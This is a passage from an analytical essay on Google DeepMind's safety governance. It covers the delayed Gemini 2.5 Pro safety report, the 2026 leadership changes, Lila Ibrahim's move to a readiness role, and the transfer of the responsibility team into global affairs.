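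Ibrahim also said that AI is still at a very early stage. This suggests another defence, that a company can learn from the mistakes of today's models before it builds more dangerous ones. That would work if the dangers grew gradually and the early failures resembled the later ones. There is some reason to doubt this, because Ibrahim told Royle that the pandemic was a reminder that catastrophic risks are not always the ones people see coming.

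## How has the arrangement held up, and what changed in 2026?

By 2025 Ibrahim oversaw both operations and safety work at Google DeepMind, the same unit that built the models. Under this arrangement, Google still released a leading model weeks before publishing the model's safety report. Most of the arrangement ended in 2026. Ibrahim left the COO post in January, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August, and in September Google moved about 90 responsibility staff into the division that handles its lobbying.

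### The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which AI companies usually describe how they built and tested a model. It called the release "experimental". But within days it had given hundreds of millions of free users access to the model, according to an August 2025 TIME report.

Gemini's head of product, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google had already run safety tests. She said it would publish a model card once it had collected feedback and was ready for the full launch. Waiting would be reasonable for a small trial, but it is hard to defend for a model that anyone could use.

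The details then came out in stages. The last date in this table comes from *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini* (Nolan, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | What Google published |
|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, with no safety report |
| 16 April | A short model card with a brief section on safety tests |
| 28 April | A 17-page document with the results of specific tests |
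| Late June | A longer technical report |

Google had made several promises about such reports. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, traced the first to a White House meeting in July 2023, where Google agreed to publish a report with every major release that advanced the state of the art. It accepted a similar G7 code that October. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under Paragraph VIII, companies are to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models.

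British parliamentarians based their complaint on the Seoul text, which came from a summit the UK had co-hosted. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Hassabis with 63 signatories, including the former defence secretary Lord Browne. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". It asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when.

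A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had checked the model. The spokesperson also named three private testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google said it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

The critics' strongest complaint was about the outside testers. Google could have complied with paragraph VIII in a sentence or two, but it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether the British or American institute had tested the model, and its document of 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. In a background paper, PauseAI called this an explicit violation. It made a weaker claim about the late report, writing only that it broke the "spirit" of a different commitment.

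The date the institute received the model matters more than the date of the report, because testers who receive a model after its release cannot influence the decision to release it. Google may still have kept to the wording of the pledge, which called for independent evaluators only "as appropriate".

Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. xAI had published nothing for Grok 4 more than a month after its release. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to meet even these basic promises were "clearly releasing models too quickly".

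Neither the letter nor the coverage in Fortune and TIME mentioned Ibrahim. She oversaw frontier safety at the time, so the testing fell within her area. It is unclear who decided when to publish the results, or whether she objected. The known facts do not reflect well on the arrangement she helped to run, because Google kept to its launch date without waiting for the safety report.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced an expanded partnership with the government testers at the UK AI Security Institute (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*). The letter may have encouraged this, but the two sides were already working together.

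### From operations to "readiness"

In January 2026 Ibrahim became chief AI readiness officer. According to TIME, she tries to anticipate what AI will be able to do and makes sure her teams have studied the consequences. When new abilities arrive, she also has to be ready to test them and help set policies. She does some of this work for Google and some with governments' AI safety institutes, scientists, economists and other organisations.

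Ibrahim's main argument for the job was that "we're never going to have as much time to prepare as now," as she told TIME. She wanted the company to build AI with communities "so it doesn't just happen to them," a concern she had also raised in 2024. She expects every AI company to have a readiness officer eventually.

The profile is short and relies mostly on her own account, and the magazine disclosed that it has a technology partnership with Google. The profile doesn't specify what she has the power to decide. A chief operating officer usually controls staff and budgets, while a readiness officer might only give advice. Royle described the move as a promotion, which may be right, but it is hard to judge without knowing whether she can still delay a release.

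If Ibrahim gave up central operations in January, as her new title suggests, one clear advantage was that she no longer had to balance launching models against reviewing them.

Google does not appear to have announced a new COO. It is also unclear whether Ibrahim still co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council. In March 2026, Google DeepMind's web page on responsibility still listed her as co-chair with King, but it also listed her as COO, a job she had left two months earlier. The page was evidently out of date, so it is weak evidence that she had remained co-chair.

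Tom Lue, a lawyer and formerly DeepMind's general counsel, may have taken over some of Ibrahim's former responsibilities. Stanford University's undated profile *Tom Lue* describes him as Google DeepMind's vice-president of frontier AI global affairs, overseeing its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. Ibrahim's duties in 2025 covered all of these areas, but Lue could have been running the teams under her before January.

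### The leadership change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Pichai told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Hassabis would also continue to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Google DeepMind as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, and nobody took over the title of chief executive.

Dean's departure became public the same day. After 27 years at Google, he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that three other prominent Google researchers joined Dean and that Alphabet was a founding investor.

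Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could concentrate on the future of AGI. Hassabis told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and wanted time to think about "the big picture". Both men were cheerful about the company's position in their notes, which Google published. But Pichai also wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work", and accelerating the work had been his main reason for the merger three years earlier.

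Reporters put more weight on Google's difficulties. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its June launch date and was still unreleased. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, had gone to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* also cited a source who said Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent models than Hassabis. Google did not attribute the changes to the delays, and a spokesperson told Axios that the Hassabis and Dean moves were unconnected.

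These explanations are compatible. Hassabis may well have wanted more science and less management, and Pichai had good reason to agree when the main product was late.

A dispute over military work may also have played a part. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June after trying to enlist Dean as an ally. Some London staff began a union campaign. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) traces that campaign to Google's decision in 2025 to drop its promise not to build weapons.

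Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told The Verge that the Pentagon deal may have contributed to both men's moves. This is an outsider's guess, slightly supported in Dean's case by his comment to the *New York Times* that a company not listed on the stock market could make choices that were not purely financial.

The change also reopened the question of how separate Google DeepMind was from the rest of Google. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, described a shift of leadership away from London. Three Google DeepMind engineers made the same point to Nolan, and one called the loss of a chief executive a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the unit would keep its own leaders and its autonomy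 in research.

The engineers' reading is more persuasive. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in California and has a lower title than Hassabis had. Google's next decision also took a whole team out of the unit.

As in 2023, neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Ibrahim. Pichai said Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers, but he did not mention safety and responsibility. That may have been an ordinary omission in a short note, but it left their place in the new structure unclear.

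### The move to global affairs

Three weeks later, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google would move its AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs. Woo had seen an internal email and discussions on a staff message board. DIGITIMES described the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

The team of about 90 did some of the company's most sensitive testing. It checked Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as whether they could help someone make a weapon. It also studied how people interact with chatbots and the psychological effects, according to Drecksler's (2026) summary of Woo's report, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs*.

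Team members objected that the move would make their research less independent and their warnings less reliable. They expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing and feared they would then fail to ask the right questions. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reported that some asked to join research teams staying in Google DeepMind, but managers refused.

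The worry about access is understandable because someone testing a model for biological risks needs to know what went into its training and which abilities its developers are trying to add. Testers learn much of this by working alongside the developers. Google could protect the team's access by giving it a formal right to see models and training plans early, but it is not clear that the company has done so.

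Leaving the unit that has to launch Gemini could have made the team freer to criticise, but global affairs has its own interest in the results. Its lobbyists have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and a study showing that a chatbot harms some of its users would make that harder. An independent office reporting to Alphabet's board would have avoided both conflicts.

Google denied that the change would weaken its safety work. It said many teams across the company worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

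Google wanted responsibility staff near one another this time, almost the opposite of its reason in 2024, when it wanted responsible AI researchers near the people building the models. Either reason can justify a reorganisation, but Google did not explain why working near the model builders had become less important, even though it expected the models to become more capable.

The case for the move is stronger than Google's short statement suggests. In 2024 the company had put other responsibility staff in its Trust and Safety group, which was part of global affairs, according to *Wired*'s *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. The 2026 transfer therefore brought related teams into one division, which could help Google compare tests across products and avoid duplicating work.

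Some safety work probably stayed in Google DeepMind. The refused requests show that research groups remained there, possibly including the technical researchers who study how to keep advanced AI under control. It is unclear whether the RSC and the AGI Safety Council changed. Even if neither did, they would now depend partly on another division for evidence about weapons risks.

Ibrahim does not appear to have commented on the transfer. TIME's profile of her, published on 27 August, the same day as Drecksler's summary, did not mention it. Her silence is awkward because her new job overlaps with the team's work. She is supposed to make sure that her teams have studied the effects of future AI, and the responsibility team studied the effects of AI already in use. If the team was one of hers, she either lost it or now has to work with it across a divisional boundary.

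Another dispute has since made it harder to learn how the change is working. In November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that staff in London were protesting non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company. Many had signed one as a condition of employment. Wilkins (2026) recounted in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion of the terms.

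It is doubtful that Google could or would enforce the agreements against a whistleblower. One employee thought this hardly mattered, because the purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The report did not connect the agreements with the responsibility team. But if the team's members signed the same terms, they would risk a legal dispute by saying publicly that they believed global affairs was holding back a finding.
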